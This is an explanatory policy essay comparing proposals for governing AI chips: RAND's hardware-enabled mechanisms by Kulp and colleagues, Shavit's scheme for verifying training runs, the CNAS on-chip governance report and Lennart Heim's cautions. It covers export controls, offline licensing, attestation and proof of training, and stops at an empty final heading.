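# Gabriel Kulp's work on hardware-enabled mechanisms compared with related proposals for governing AI chips

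## What Kulp and his co-authors proposed

Developers train and run large AI models on AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Compute governance means influencing how people develop and use AI by controlling or monitoring these chips. Chips are easier to control than algorithms or datasets, which anyone can copy and send abroad in minutes, because they are physical objects that very few firms can make. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, and a small number of companies such as ASML supply the machinery. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at them need not affect ordinary computing.

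The United States already restricts sales of AI chips through export controls, which cover advanced AI chips under classification number 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced these controls in October 2022 and widened them a year later. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required exporters to get a licence to send such items to a long list of countries. Officials would presume denial for Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and approval for the rest, unless the buyer had its headquarters or parent company in Macau or an embargoed country. The policy has since changed, and Alasdair Phillips-Robins, who advised the US commerce secretary from 2023 to 2025, describes the current rules in AI Frontiers as an effort to keep exported chips a generation behind.

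Officials decide on a licence once, before the sale, and it is much harder to know what happens to the chip afterwards. CSIS's *Digitizing Export Controls* describes how they check buyers before granting a licence and inspect some sites later, which takes staff and a presence overseas. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sets out three adversaries these officials face: well-resourced buyers with links to a state, companies that purchase through shell firms, and brokers whose main business is passing chips on. An ordinary chip works as well for a smuggler's customer as it did for the first buyer.

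Gabriel Kulp, a technology and security policy fellow at the research organisation RAND, studies whether the chip itself could help with this. MATS's profile of Kulp also lists work on protecting the most sensitive AI data centres and on technical ways to verify agreements about AI.

### An exemption in return for safeguards

On 18 January 2024, RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper by Kulp and six co-authors, including the compute-governance researcher Lennart Heim. The paper introduced the term in its title, which later writers mostly shorten to "hardware-enabled mechanism" (HEM). A HEM is a feature of an AI chip or related hardware that enforces a rule about the chip's use or helps verify compliance.

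The RAND paper's subtitle states its policy aim in the government's words. BIS ended its October 2023 rule with a list of questions for the public, and headed one of them "Developing technical solutions to exempt items otherwise classified under ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090". The subtitle repeats that heading with "ECCNs" spelled out. BIS wanted proposals that would stop controlled chips from working together in large numbers to train powerful models that could have both military and civilian uses. It wrote that chips with such a limit "could then be exempted". It asked how hard each design would be to bypass, how long it would take to reach the market, what it would cost, and whether anybody would buy the result.

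So the proposal began as a way to loosen a control. A chip above the performance threshold needs a licence whatever its owner means to do with it, but a manufacturer might be able to sell a fast chip more freely if safeguards in the hardware prevented the uses that worry the US government. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the same October 2023 rule dropped interconnect bandwidth (the speed of the links between chips) from the measurements that decide whether a chip falls under 3A090, so slower links alone would no longer exempt a chip. The question about technical solutions offered a new way to exempt chips whose links stayed slow even when the buyer wanted them faster.

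Other organizations also took this up. The Semiconductor Industry Association submitted its *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) the day before the RAND paper appeared, and the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Response to Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Request for Comments* concentrated on this question. The legal step looks modest. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* points out that a 2018 statute lets BIS attach conditions to export licences, and that the controls already depend on a chip's technical characteristics. Legislators have since considered a different use of the idea. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that a 2025 bill would require security mechanisms on exported 3A090 and 4A090 chips.

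### Offline licensing

Kulp and his co-authors discussed two mechanisms. One is offline licensing, in which a chip runs, or runs at full capacity, only while it holds a valid signed licence. The licence is a small digital file that the chip reads, unrelated to the export licence that a government grants to a seller. O'Gara and colleagues credit the RAND paper with dividing the scheme into three parts: licences, meters that count how much the chip has done, and throttling, which slows or stops the chip when its allowance runs out.

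A few months later, James Petrie turned this outline into a specific design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024). Petrie, who later co-authored the 2025 paper with Kulp, wanted the simplest version that could work.

1. The chip's owner applies to a regulator and gives the device ID of each chip. An email would do.
2. If the regulator approves, it writes a licence that names one device, carries a serial number and states an allowance. It signs the file with a private cryptographic key that nobody else holds.
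3. The owner loads the file onto the chip. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which sits in its firmware. It also checks that the device ID is its own, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the allowance is a sensible figure.
4. If everything matches, the chip records the serial number, adds the allowance to its meter and runs normally while the meter counts down.
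5. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If there is none, it does no further computation.

The signature prevents forged licences, the device ID ties each licence to one chip, and the rising serial number makes each licence work only once. The chip needs no connection to the regulator, so the scheme suits data centres that keep their machines off the internet for security. The regulator enforces its rules by refusing to renew licences if, for example, an inspector finds chips missing from a data centre. The missing chips' existing licences then run out, wherever the chips are.

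How long a licence lasts depends on its allowance. Petrie's sample licence permits 10^15 clock cycles, which is about a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second, a plausible speed for such a chip. A small allowance gives tight control but requires frequent renewals, most of which Petrie expects owners to automate. The chip also needs tamper-resistant memory to record which licences it has used, and Petrie guesses that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. If every licence used up one bit, a hundred bits would last less than two years of weekly renewals.

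Petrie chose to meter clock cycles because every chip can count them and because he only wanted to switch chips on or off. But a cycle count doesn't distinguish between kinds of work, so a week of weather modelling counts the same as a week of training a language model. The RAND paper had suggested a longer list of things to meter, including energy, arithmetic operations, data moved to and from memory, and data sent to other chips. Some of these track particular kinds of work (heavy traffic between chips, for example, is typical of a large training run), so a regulator could in principle ration training and leave other uses alone. Using several meters together would also make a false reading easier to spot.

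Parts of this exist in commercial products. Many computers already check a manufacturer's signature on their firmware before they start, and Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors. On that basis, Petrie thought a firmware version could reach new and already-sold chips within 12 months in the best case, and a sturdier hardware version could follow in two to four years. Progress has been slower than his best case. More than two years later, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) cited recent surveys that found enforcement mechanisms were still largely policy proposals, with little that an engineer could build from. It also objects that the proposed controls are binary and argues for continuous ones.

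### The fixed set

The other mechanism, the fixed set, leaves each chip free to run but limits its high-speed communication to a predetermined group of other chips.

This matters because chips must exchange data during large training runs. No single chip could finish a run in a useful time, so developers divide the job among thousands. In the most common arrangement, groups of chips process different batches of data, and each group calculates how the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) should change. The groups then average these changes before starting the next step. For very large models, developers also split the model itself across chips, which adds traffic. All this data travels over the interconnect, the high-speed links between chips, and if those links are slow, the chips spend their time waiting for data.

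In its question, BIS had given the example of a set of up to 256 AI chips, with their supporting processors and network cards, that could not communicate with anything outside the set at more than 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Each device would prove its membership to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a key held in a tamper-proof part of the silicon. In the RAND version, as O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the manufacturer assembles the chips into a pod and authorises each to connect only with the others in it. The chips test themselves for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they find any. Nothing slows down inside the pod, so the buyer can still run finished models and train small or medium ones.

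A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, one set of 256 chips would need about 31 years to do that much computation. A cluster of 16,384 chips would need about 177 days.

If the developer bought 64 sets and joined them over the slow links, training would take twice as long as on a single set. In the same invented run, the model has a trillion parameters at two bytes each, and training takes a million steps. In each step, the 64 sets compute for about 15 seconds, and then every set has to pass on 2,000 gigabytes of changes, which takes more than half an hour at 1 gigabyte per second. The run would last about 64 years.

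But this depends on the sets exchanging changes at every step. If they did so once every 500 steps, the wait would average 4 seconds a step and the run would finish in about 223 days, ignoring any loss in how well the model learns. Researchers are working hard on such training methods because developers want to spread runs over several sites for commercial reasons. O'Gara and colleagues expect better decentralised training to undermine cluster-size limits and reports of cluster activity more than licensing and location checks. That seems right, and it makes offline licensing the more durable of RAND's two ideas, because a licence meters each chip wherever it is, while fixed sets rely on training needing frequent exchanges between them.

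Fixed sets of chips also create a maintenance problem, because operators of large clusters must regularly replace failed chips, and a set that accepts only its original members cannot take replacements. The 2025 paper therefore considers an adjustable cap, under which chips check one another's identity and a regulator can raise or lower the number that may connect. But the mechanism for changing the cap remotely would also need to be secured, and the paper leaves open whether such changes can be safe against even moderately well-funded opponents.

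### The owner as adversary

Much of the RAND paper covers the security threats that HEMs might face, how someone might compromise them, and the protections against each. Security features on a chip normally protect its owner from outsiders, but the person who wants to defeat an HEM may be the one who has the chip and unlimited time alone with it.

The 2025 paper sorts such owners by how much they would spend and how much they would mind being caught. They range from owners who would spend little and fear discovery, through those who would spend a lot but still want to stay hidden, to those who would spend heavily and not care who knew. Protections also vary in strength. Tamper-evident hardware shows an inspector that somebody has interfered with it. Tamper-resistant hardware makes tampering too expensive for some attackers, and tamper-proof hardware makes it too expensive for any relevant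 attacker. Some designs also respond to tampering, for instance by erasing their keys. Which protection is enough depends on the owner. Visible damage may deter a cloud company that expects inspections, but it would do little to deter a government that has already decided to break the rules.

Most research on tamper protection concerns low-power devices such as smart cards. AI chips draw hundreds of watts, so any protective enclosure has to let out a lot of heat without giving attackers a way in. It also has to be extremely reliable, because even if each chip raised a false alarm only once in ten years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 27 a day.

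A simple mechanism has fewer parts to defend, and a narrow one gives its controller less power to abuse. Of RAND's two mechanisms, the licence that counts clock cycles is simple, but whoever signs the licences can shut down any use of the chip, including harmless ones. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, which would at least stop any one of them from acting alone. The other mechanism, a fixed set, is much narrower because it constrains only large clusters, but it requires more of the hardware.

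### From export control to verification

The paper that Kulp wrote with Aidan O'Gara and eight others grew out of an August 2024 workshop for specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It keeps offline licensing and develops the fixed set into a broader study of cluster configuration. The biggest change is its purpose, which is to let a developer or a country prove things about its own computing to people who do not trust it. The RAND paper was about what an American exporter could safely sell. O'Gara and colleagues reason that rivals who cannot check on each other will suspect each other of cheating and cut corners on safety to keep up.

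Their four mechanisms follow from this. Verifiable training and inference (running a finished model) would have chips issue signed reports about their work. The easiest report would give the amount of computation performed. A harder one would show whether the work was AI training at all, and the hardest would confirm details, such as whether a dataset contained material relevant to weapons, without revealing the data. Verifiable cluster configuration would show how many chips took part in a run, since an accurate count from only half the chips would understate the total computation. A regulator could also cap the number of chips, but would not have to. Kulp and his co-authors would reserve offline licensing for cases where the risk is high or the owner is not trusted.

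Location verification is the remaining mechanism, and the closest to present-day export enforcement. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its answer with a key only it holds, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Using several servers can narrow the area. Internet routes are slow and indirect, so the estimates are rough, and O'Gara and colleagues do not know how precise they could be near the borders of restricted countries. A late answer proves little, but a regulator could treat any chip that fails to show it is somewhere permitted as suspect. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites the RAND paper, goes further and proposes that new chips work only if they attest to their location.

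Verification reports must contain enough detail to satisfy an outsider without revealing trade secrets or, in a military setting, state secrets. A leak could show competitors what works and speed up the race that the scheme is meant to calm. The authors recall the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency designed in the 1990s with a backdoor for government eavesdropping. It drew objections about privacy and technical weaknesses and never came into wide use. The authors would monitor only the most powerful systems and limit each report to specified facts. They leave basic engineering questions unanswered: which quantities to measure, whether the chips or the network equipment should measure them, and how to make one scheme work across data centres that different suppliers have wired differently.

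Kulp continued this work in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which addresses agreements between states. He contributed mainly on hardware mechanisms and on how to implement technical checks securely.

Delay weakens all of these designs, because manufacturers keep shipping chips that lack such mechanisms and cannot be governed this way. O'Gara and colleagues therefore favour measures that could reach existing chips, perhaps through a firmware update, over those that need a new chip and several years of development. But an update cannot add physical protection to a chip built without it, and Petrie concedes that his firmware design remains open to physical attack. He is counting on such attacks being too expensive and unreliable to repeat across thousands of chips.

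## Shavit's scheme for verifying how models were trained

In March 2023, ten months before the RAND paper, Yonadav Shavit of Harvard University took up a problem that chip licences do not solve. If a government bans certain large training runs, or rival countries agree to avoid them, they need a way to be confident that nobody has used thousands of specialised chips for one. Visiting the data centre would not be enough, because harmful and harmless models train on the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data.

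*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) compares verifying how models were trained to monitoring uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or bomb material and international inspectors check which. Chinchilla is a language model that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues described in 2022, and training it took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Shavit uses it and hypothetical larger versions as examples of runs that inspectors might want to catch. The rules could limit a run's total computation, its data, the finished model's test scores, or some combination. Shavit assumes that the developer may want to cheat, but only if it can still appear compliant.

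### Snapshots, transcripts and inspections

During a large training run, each chip holds a share of the model's weights, or parameters. In the scheme's first step, the firmware briefly freezes a chip at random moments, copies its share to the owner's storage and computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the copy. The chip keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. The owner cannot later pass off different weights as the original, because their hash would not match. The timing has to be random because the owner could otherwise swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.

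A snapshot reveals little by itself, so the developer also keeps a training transcript: the code and settings, the training data in the order they were used, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals (checkpoints). The developer first gives the inspectors only hashes of these files. Later it loads the files themselves onto a small, isolated cluster that both sides trust. The cluster checks that the files match the hashes, re-runs parts of the training and tests whether the run obeyed the rules. It then reports a pass or a fail to the inspectors, who never see the data or the model.

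Shavit wants inspectors to examine a random sample of chips, either on site or at a neutral location, because owners might tamper with chips that report their logs remotely. The inspectors check each chip's serial number, which also shows that the owner has not secretly resold it, then read the stored hashes and look for physical damage. Each hash must match a training run that the owner has declared and that the rules permit.

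Sampling works only if there is a complete list of chips to sample from. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips. Shavit proposes that an international consortium monitor these plants' production lines, follow the chips through packaging and keep a directory of owners. The directory would miss many older chips, which governments may be unable to find.

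The logging also has a large gap. Shavit had no straightforward way to tell a training run from an unrelated job, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. The guarantee would cover only the chips that the owner agreed to have monitored, and anyone trying to cheat would presumably use the others.

### How many chips to inspect

Shavit's formula gives the number of chips, s, to inspect in each monitoring period of m days:

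s ≥ (m / T) × log(1 − p) / log(1 − q), where q = (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−fm))

Here p is the desired probability of catching the run, H is the run's size in FLOP and T is its length in days. The owner has C chips, and a is the number of FLOP each can do per day, so H / (aTC) is the smallest share of the chips that could finish the run in time. The last bracket is the chance that a participating chip logged at least one snapshot during the period, if it logs f snapshots per day on average. With one snapshot every ten days, that chance is about 95% over a month.

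In a simpler case, a forbidden run used 1% of the chips, and each of those chips holds a snapshot of it. There is a 99% chance that the run didn't use a randomly chosen chip. The chance that it used none of 230 such chips is 0.99^230, or about 0.1, so inspecting 230 gives a 90% chance of finding at least one that it used. The number of inspections needed is nearly the same whether the owner has ten thousand chips or a million, provided the run used 1% of them.

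Shavit's figures include a nearly identical case. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, over a full year would take ten Nvidia H100 chips, or 1% of a stock of 1,000. The formula gives 243 inspections a year, about 20 a month. That number exceeds 230 mainly because a few chips would have no snapshot yet. The table shows the inspections needed each year for a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end.

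| Training run | FLOP | Owner has 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10^23 | 132 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| Imagined Chinchilla, 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Imagined Chinchilla, 1 trillion parameters | 1.27 × 10^26 | Too few chips | 60 | 6,020 |

Large runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. Faster chips make detection harder, since a run of a given size then needs fewer of them. Assuming chips three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that catching a 10^25 FLOP run anywhere among ten million chips would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

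Shavit finds that using fewer chips for longer lowers a developer's chance of detection by less than 5%, because each chip then faces more rounds of inspection. Collusion is a greater threat. If several companies each lend a few chips to a shared run, inspectors have to treat all the companies' chips as one stock, which is practical only for the largest runs. The guarantee also applies only to runs at least twice the size of the legal limit, since snapshots from before a run reaches the limit look like those of a legal run.

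### Telling a true transcript from a false one

These calculations hold only if inspectors can recognise a false transcript. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original and would not reproduce it exactly, because small hardware-level differences accumulate. Shavit instead drew on proof of learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 as a way for developers to prove that a model was theirs. The checker picks some pairs of consecutive checkpoints, retrains from the first of each pair on the recorded data, and accepts the record if the result is close enough to the second.

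Other researchers soon found ways to construct logs that passed the check using less compute than honest training would have, as *SciCheck* (2026) recounts. Shavit poses a harder problem, called Proof-of-Training-Transcript. Jia's forger is an outsider who has the finished model but not its history, whereas Shavit's is the developer, who knows the true history and might use more compute to hide it than the original run took. A solution would accept nearly all honest transcripts, take little compute to run, and ensure that producing a substantially false transcript that passes takes a great deal of compute.

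Shavit did not have one and left it to later research, but the paper suggests some partial defences. Developers could start every run from random weights generated from a short seed by a known procedure, so that nobody could present one long run as several short ones. They could also commit to their data and settings before training, when they cannot yet know what weights the chips will record. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. Shavit noted that committing to the data beforehand does not obviously work for online reinforcement learning, because the data do not exist yet.

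### When training resembles ordinary use

That exception now matters a great deal. In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Producing these attempts, called rollouts, is inference, the same work chips do when customers use a model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that this kind of training spends most of its time generating rollouts. The run described in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) used a small group of machines to update the weights and a larger group to produce rollouts. The larger group received new weights after updates.

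Snapshots could still work after this change, because the machines producing rollouts also hold a recent copy of the weights. Shavit suggested in a footnote that chips could log the weights during inference too. But a regulator that exempted inference, perhaps to spare companies the cost, would miss most of the run. Suppose the run used 1% of an owner's chips, but only a fifth of those updated weights. If only that fifth kept snapshots, the share of the owner's chips with snapshots from the run would fall to 0.2%, and inspectors would need to check about 1,150 chips instead of 230.

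The transcript is affected more, because it would have to include the rollouts, the random seeds behind them and the scores, and inspectors would have to confirm that the declared model produced that text. A tiny numerical difference can change one word and then everything after it. *What Broke & Why* also warns that some methods of speeding up rollouts change how the model behaves, so even an honest record might be hard to reproduce. This stage usually begins with an already trained model, so the rule about random starting weights cannot apply, and the transcript has to lead back to an earlier run that inspectors have also verified.

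Some newer work tries to distinguish training from inference without a transcript. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses physical measurements of 17 models and finds that a single weight update can be detected amid inference, at least in the configurations tested. This method would help less with chips that only produce rollouts and never perform an update. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking a data centre's workloads for a property that inference naturally has and frontier training necessarily lacks. The paper argues that even a training algorithm designed to evade the test could not pass. If that holds, this approach may suit reinforcement learning better, since inspectors would not need to detect the update itself.

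### What proofs of training can do now

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) comes closest to a working version of Shavit's transcript check. Its system records a fingerprint of the weights at every step and replays a random 1% of steps during training. A developer who falsified 230 steps would escape detection about one time in ten, which is roughly the same arithmetic as for the chips. In tests on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the system almost always detected undeclared changes to the data at levels that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. It added at most 19% to the training time of the 2-billion-parameter model. Shavit had warned that developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than 20%.

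The system's security depends on a disguised program running on the developer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge or alter this program. A company that wants a place on a public leaderboard might not try to, but a government with physical control of the machines probably would. The system also certifies only the run that the developer declares, so showing that there were no other runs would still require something like Shavit's snapshots.

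Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data, could in principle replace the trusted cluster. Shavit considered them too slow for large models. The proofs have since improved, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove individual steps of fine-tuning, usually when the fine-tuning changes only a small added component. But Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, still consider it impractical to prove every step of training a large language model. They instead prove how well a finished model does on a test that the auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. For a model of 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. Such a proof could support a rule about what a model can do, but it would not show how much computation or what data was used to train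 it.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a way to verify a full training run in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. The developer would commit to its data, starting weights and procedure, devices on the network would record traffic between machines, and an auditor would demand proofs of randomly chosen calculations. They estimate that this would add about 2–10% to training costs and that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away. Their design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, for which they suggest starting with maths and coding tasks that a program can score. It also depends on a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of how each weight should change. Nobody had yet demonstrated such a proof for a model of even a million parameters in the arithmetic that AI chips use, and failure to achieve one would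 force a redesign.

Forecasts for the whole approach vary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of Shavit's on-chip logging as medium and gives a timescale of one to five years. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists proof of training among the mechanisms that treaties most need and that are least mature. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), however, finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, some of them with existing hardware. These views are compatible if those agreements concern something easier to check than a model's full training history.

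Kulp's later work with Baker and colleagues also includes on-chip logs and partial re-running as options. It lists one open problem as how to detect data and code designed to fool a partial re-run. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* keeps Shavit's principle of committing to records first and sampling them later, but takes the records mainly from network taps so that verification doesn't have to wait for new chips.

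### Recording work or restricting it

Shavit's chips record what they do so that inspectors can detect violations afterwards, while RAND's restrict the work in advance. Shavit's method therefore needs much more ongoing cooperation from the owner, who must run the logging firmware, store checkpoints that may each take terabytes, account for every chip and let inspectors examine some. Inspectors treat a refusal as a sign of guilt. RAND's mechanisms require the owner only to keep renewing licences or to accept a fixed set, without handing over training records.

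In return, RAND's mechanisms reveal much less. The meters in its licensing scheme, which Ansari notes could build on counters already in H100 chips, might show that a large training run took place and roughly how big it was. They could not identify the model, its training data or what the model learned to do, so a permitted run and a forbidden one of the same size and structure would look alike. A fixed set does not need to record anything about the runs inside it.

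Inspectors using Shavit's scheme could tell those two runs apart, but perhaps too late. They can set a lower threshold and sample chips during training, but this requires more inspections. If they find the run only after it ends, the developer may already have copied the weights, and Shavit acknowledges that people could then run the model on consumer hardware that the scheme does not monitor.

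## The CNAS report and Lennart Heim's cautions

A single chip feature might both restrict what an owner can do and produce records that an outsider can trust. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers described such a feature in *Secure, Governable Chips*, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published on 8 January 2024, ten days before the RAND paper. Their term for HEMs was "on-chip governance mechanisms".

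Aarne, Fist and Withers argued that export controls work badly alone. The controls must be broad to be effective, which costs American firms sales and gives foreign buyers a reason to seek supply chains without American technology. Smugglers were getting chips through anyway. The three wanted rules that the chip itself would enforce and that a government could change after the sale with a software update.

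### A security module on every chip

The CNAS report's example architecture puts a hardened security module, a small protected component, on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module checks that the chip's firmware and software are valid and up to date and, where the rules require an operating licence, that the chip has a current one. If either check fails, the module blocks the chip from operating.

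The operating licence closely resembles offline licensing. It is a chip-specific key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. Either could withhold it from an owner who had obtained the chip in breach of export rules or refused a legally required check.

The firmware check is just as important. People often find flaws in complicated firmware, and an owner who wanted to escape the rules would keep a flawed version. The module prevents this by not letting the chip run until the owner installs the repaired version. But the same updates can also add restrictions, so a buyer cannot be sure that the rules at purchase will still apply a year later. CNAS stresses that the design needs no secret monitoring or back doors. That answers the worry about spying, but a foreign buyer would still depend on whoever signs the updates.

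The module also supports remote attestation, by which a chip proves to someone elsewhere what it is running. A typical exchange goes like this:

1. The verifier sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip computes a hash of the firmware and software it has loaded.
3. It signs the hash and the random number together, using a private key that the manufacturer placed inside it.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved versions.

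The random number stops the owner from replaying an old answer. A successful exchange shows which software is running, but reveals nothing about the owner's work unless that software measures the work. Aarne, Fist and Withers therefore combine attestation with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that keeps code and data safe from the rest of the machine. Software inside it could count the operations in a training run, or confirm which dataset the developer used, and sign the result without handing over the data. Shavit's inspectors would re-run parts of the training to test the developer's record, whereas inspectors using attestation would rely on the chip's hardware being intact.

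Much of the necessary technology already exists. An iPhone's hardware keeps unauthorised applications off the phone, and Google remotely checks that the chips in its data centres are uncompromised. Many online games use a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip, to stop players cheating. CNAS found that AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia all sold chips with many of the necessary features, and that AI chips had some but not all parts of the proposed architecture. The missing parts looked like moderate extensions of existing functions, but securing them against a well-funded owner would be harder.

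### How much protection, and how soon

The security a chip needs depends on where it is going. The report considers minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, which resemble the range of owners that O'Gara and colleagues later described. In a minimally adversarial setting, existing commercial protections might need only modest strengthening. Tamper-evident chips and occasional inspections could be enough against a covert adversary, but an open one would require nearly tamper-proof hardware.

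The rollout follows the same order. Manufacturers could start with a firmware update that ties a simple operating licence to the terms of an export licence. CNAS suggests this as an extra precaution for exports already planned to places with a high risk of diversion, not as a reason to approve riskier ones. Tamper-evident chips would come next, with tamper-proofing in later generations. Governments would also need a way to track who owns the chips, much as in Shavit's scheme.

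Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security within 18 months to four years of starting serious technical work. The firms would then have to build the result into a product and sell enough of it to matter. The report's estimate for development and deployment together is months in the most optimistic case and years in the most likely one.

The CNAS report called for a White House executive order setting up a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with the aim of getting these mechanisms into all export-controlled data-centre AI chips. NIST would also help fund research outside the chip companies, for instance on tamper-proof enclosures. The Department of Homeland Security would pay people to find weaknesses, perhaps starting with a public prize for breaking the security features of existing AI chips. American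 diplomats would seek common standards with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, whose firms are important to the supply chain.

CNAS's most original recommendation was that the Commerce Department promise chip firms access to export markets if they build specified security features. The idea follows advance market commitments, which governments have used to encourage vaccine development by promising to buy a product if somebody invents it. The department might agree not to extend controls to more countries, or to stop presuming that it will deny export licenses for lower-risk customers in China. The government would spend nothing, and the firms would recover sales they had lost to the controls.

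This is the same bargain that BIS had raised in October 2023 and that RAND took up. In the RAND report, Kulp and his co-authors analysed two specific mechanisms as possible answers to one export-control question. Aarne, Fist and Withers described a platform on which governments could later run many mechanisms, and a public programme to get it built. A platform is more useful if nobody yet knows which rules will be needed, but because it can do more, it is also harder to secure and harder for a buyer to accept. A fixed set can only limit the size of a cluster, whereas the owner of a chip with the security module has to trust every future update. Aarne later worked on this problem of flexible rules with Petrie in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part II* (2025).

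### Threat, assurance, mechanism

Lennart Heim co-wrote the RAND paper, but soon afterwards he argued in a blog post, *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* (2024), that enthusiasm for on-chip mechanisms "should be tempered". He still thought them worth studying, but he was concerned that people were picking mechanisms before working out what they needed them for.

Heim wants the reasoning to start with a threat model, an account of who might do what harm. The threat model determines which assurance a government needs, meaning the fact it must be able to rely on. It makes sense to choose a mechanism only after identifying that assurance.

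If the government is worried that a broker in an approved country will pass chips on to a banned buyer, it needs assurance that the chips are still where the exporter sent them, which a location check could provide. But an approved buyer might also train a dangerous model in its own data centre. Even a perfect location check would not detect this, because the chips never move. The government would need assurance about the size of training runs or about their data, which meters, fixed sets or attestation might provide.

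Heim also points out that no mechanism can distinguish good AI from bad. Hardware can count operations or limit how many chips work together, but people have to decide which quantities indicate danger, and those quantities change over time. CNAS estimates that developing secure hardware could take up to four years. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, after four years 256 chips could train a model that had once needed 4,096.

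Heim also asks what hardware adds to the alternatives. Software is cheaper and easier to correct, and export controls need no new chip. The answer depends heavily on what would happen without the mechanism. If the government would otherwise have refused the sale, a safeguarded chip gives the buyer computing power it would not have had, and any failure of the safeguard makes matters worse than a refusal. If the sale would have gone ahead anyway, even a weak safeguard is an improvement. RAND's exemption falls under the first, riskier case, so it needs much stronger hardware than a safeguard on chips that the government already allows companies to export.

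These cautions fit Heim's other work, which treats chips as one place to intervene among several. In a June 2023 interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era and what has to come after* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he discussed at length the weaknesses of targeting compute. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024), Girish Sastry, Heim and colleagues explained that compute is a good target because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply is concentrated. Governments can use it to see what developers are doing, steer resources and enforce rules. But they also warned that careless measures could invade privacy and concentrate power, and advised leaving small-scale computing alone.

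*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which Heim wrote with Tim Fist, a co-author of the CNAS report, and six others, looks at companies that rent out computing power. Such a company can keep records, verify its customers and cut off those who break the rules. The customer never holds the chip, so nobody has to make it tamper-proof against the customer. Hardware mechanisms may therefore add rather little when chips are rented. Heim has since applied the same reasoning to China in *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China*, where he and Janet Egan of CNAS argue that selling the chips outright reduces America's lead in AI for little benefit.

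In their 2024 reports, RAND and CNAS address some of Heim's points. Both take attackers seriously, and CNAS advised the Commerce Department to choose security features by studying the likely attackers in each export market. But this approach models threats to the chip, while Heim's threat model begins with the harm somebody might do with AI. RAND connects threat to mechanism more clearly because BIS had already identified the threat, and a fixed set addresses it directly. CNAS's platform is meant to serve purposes that nobody has chosen yet, so much of that connection can't be worked out until they are chosen.

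Neither report claims that a chip can recognise a harmful model. CNAS comes closest with attestation about datasets, but someone would still have to decide which datasets to forbid. CNAS makes a reasonable case that export controls are expensive and let some chips through. Its case against renting is weaker, because renting also keeps foreign customers on American chips and can start without new hardware.

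### What Washington took up

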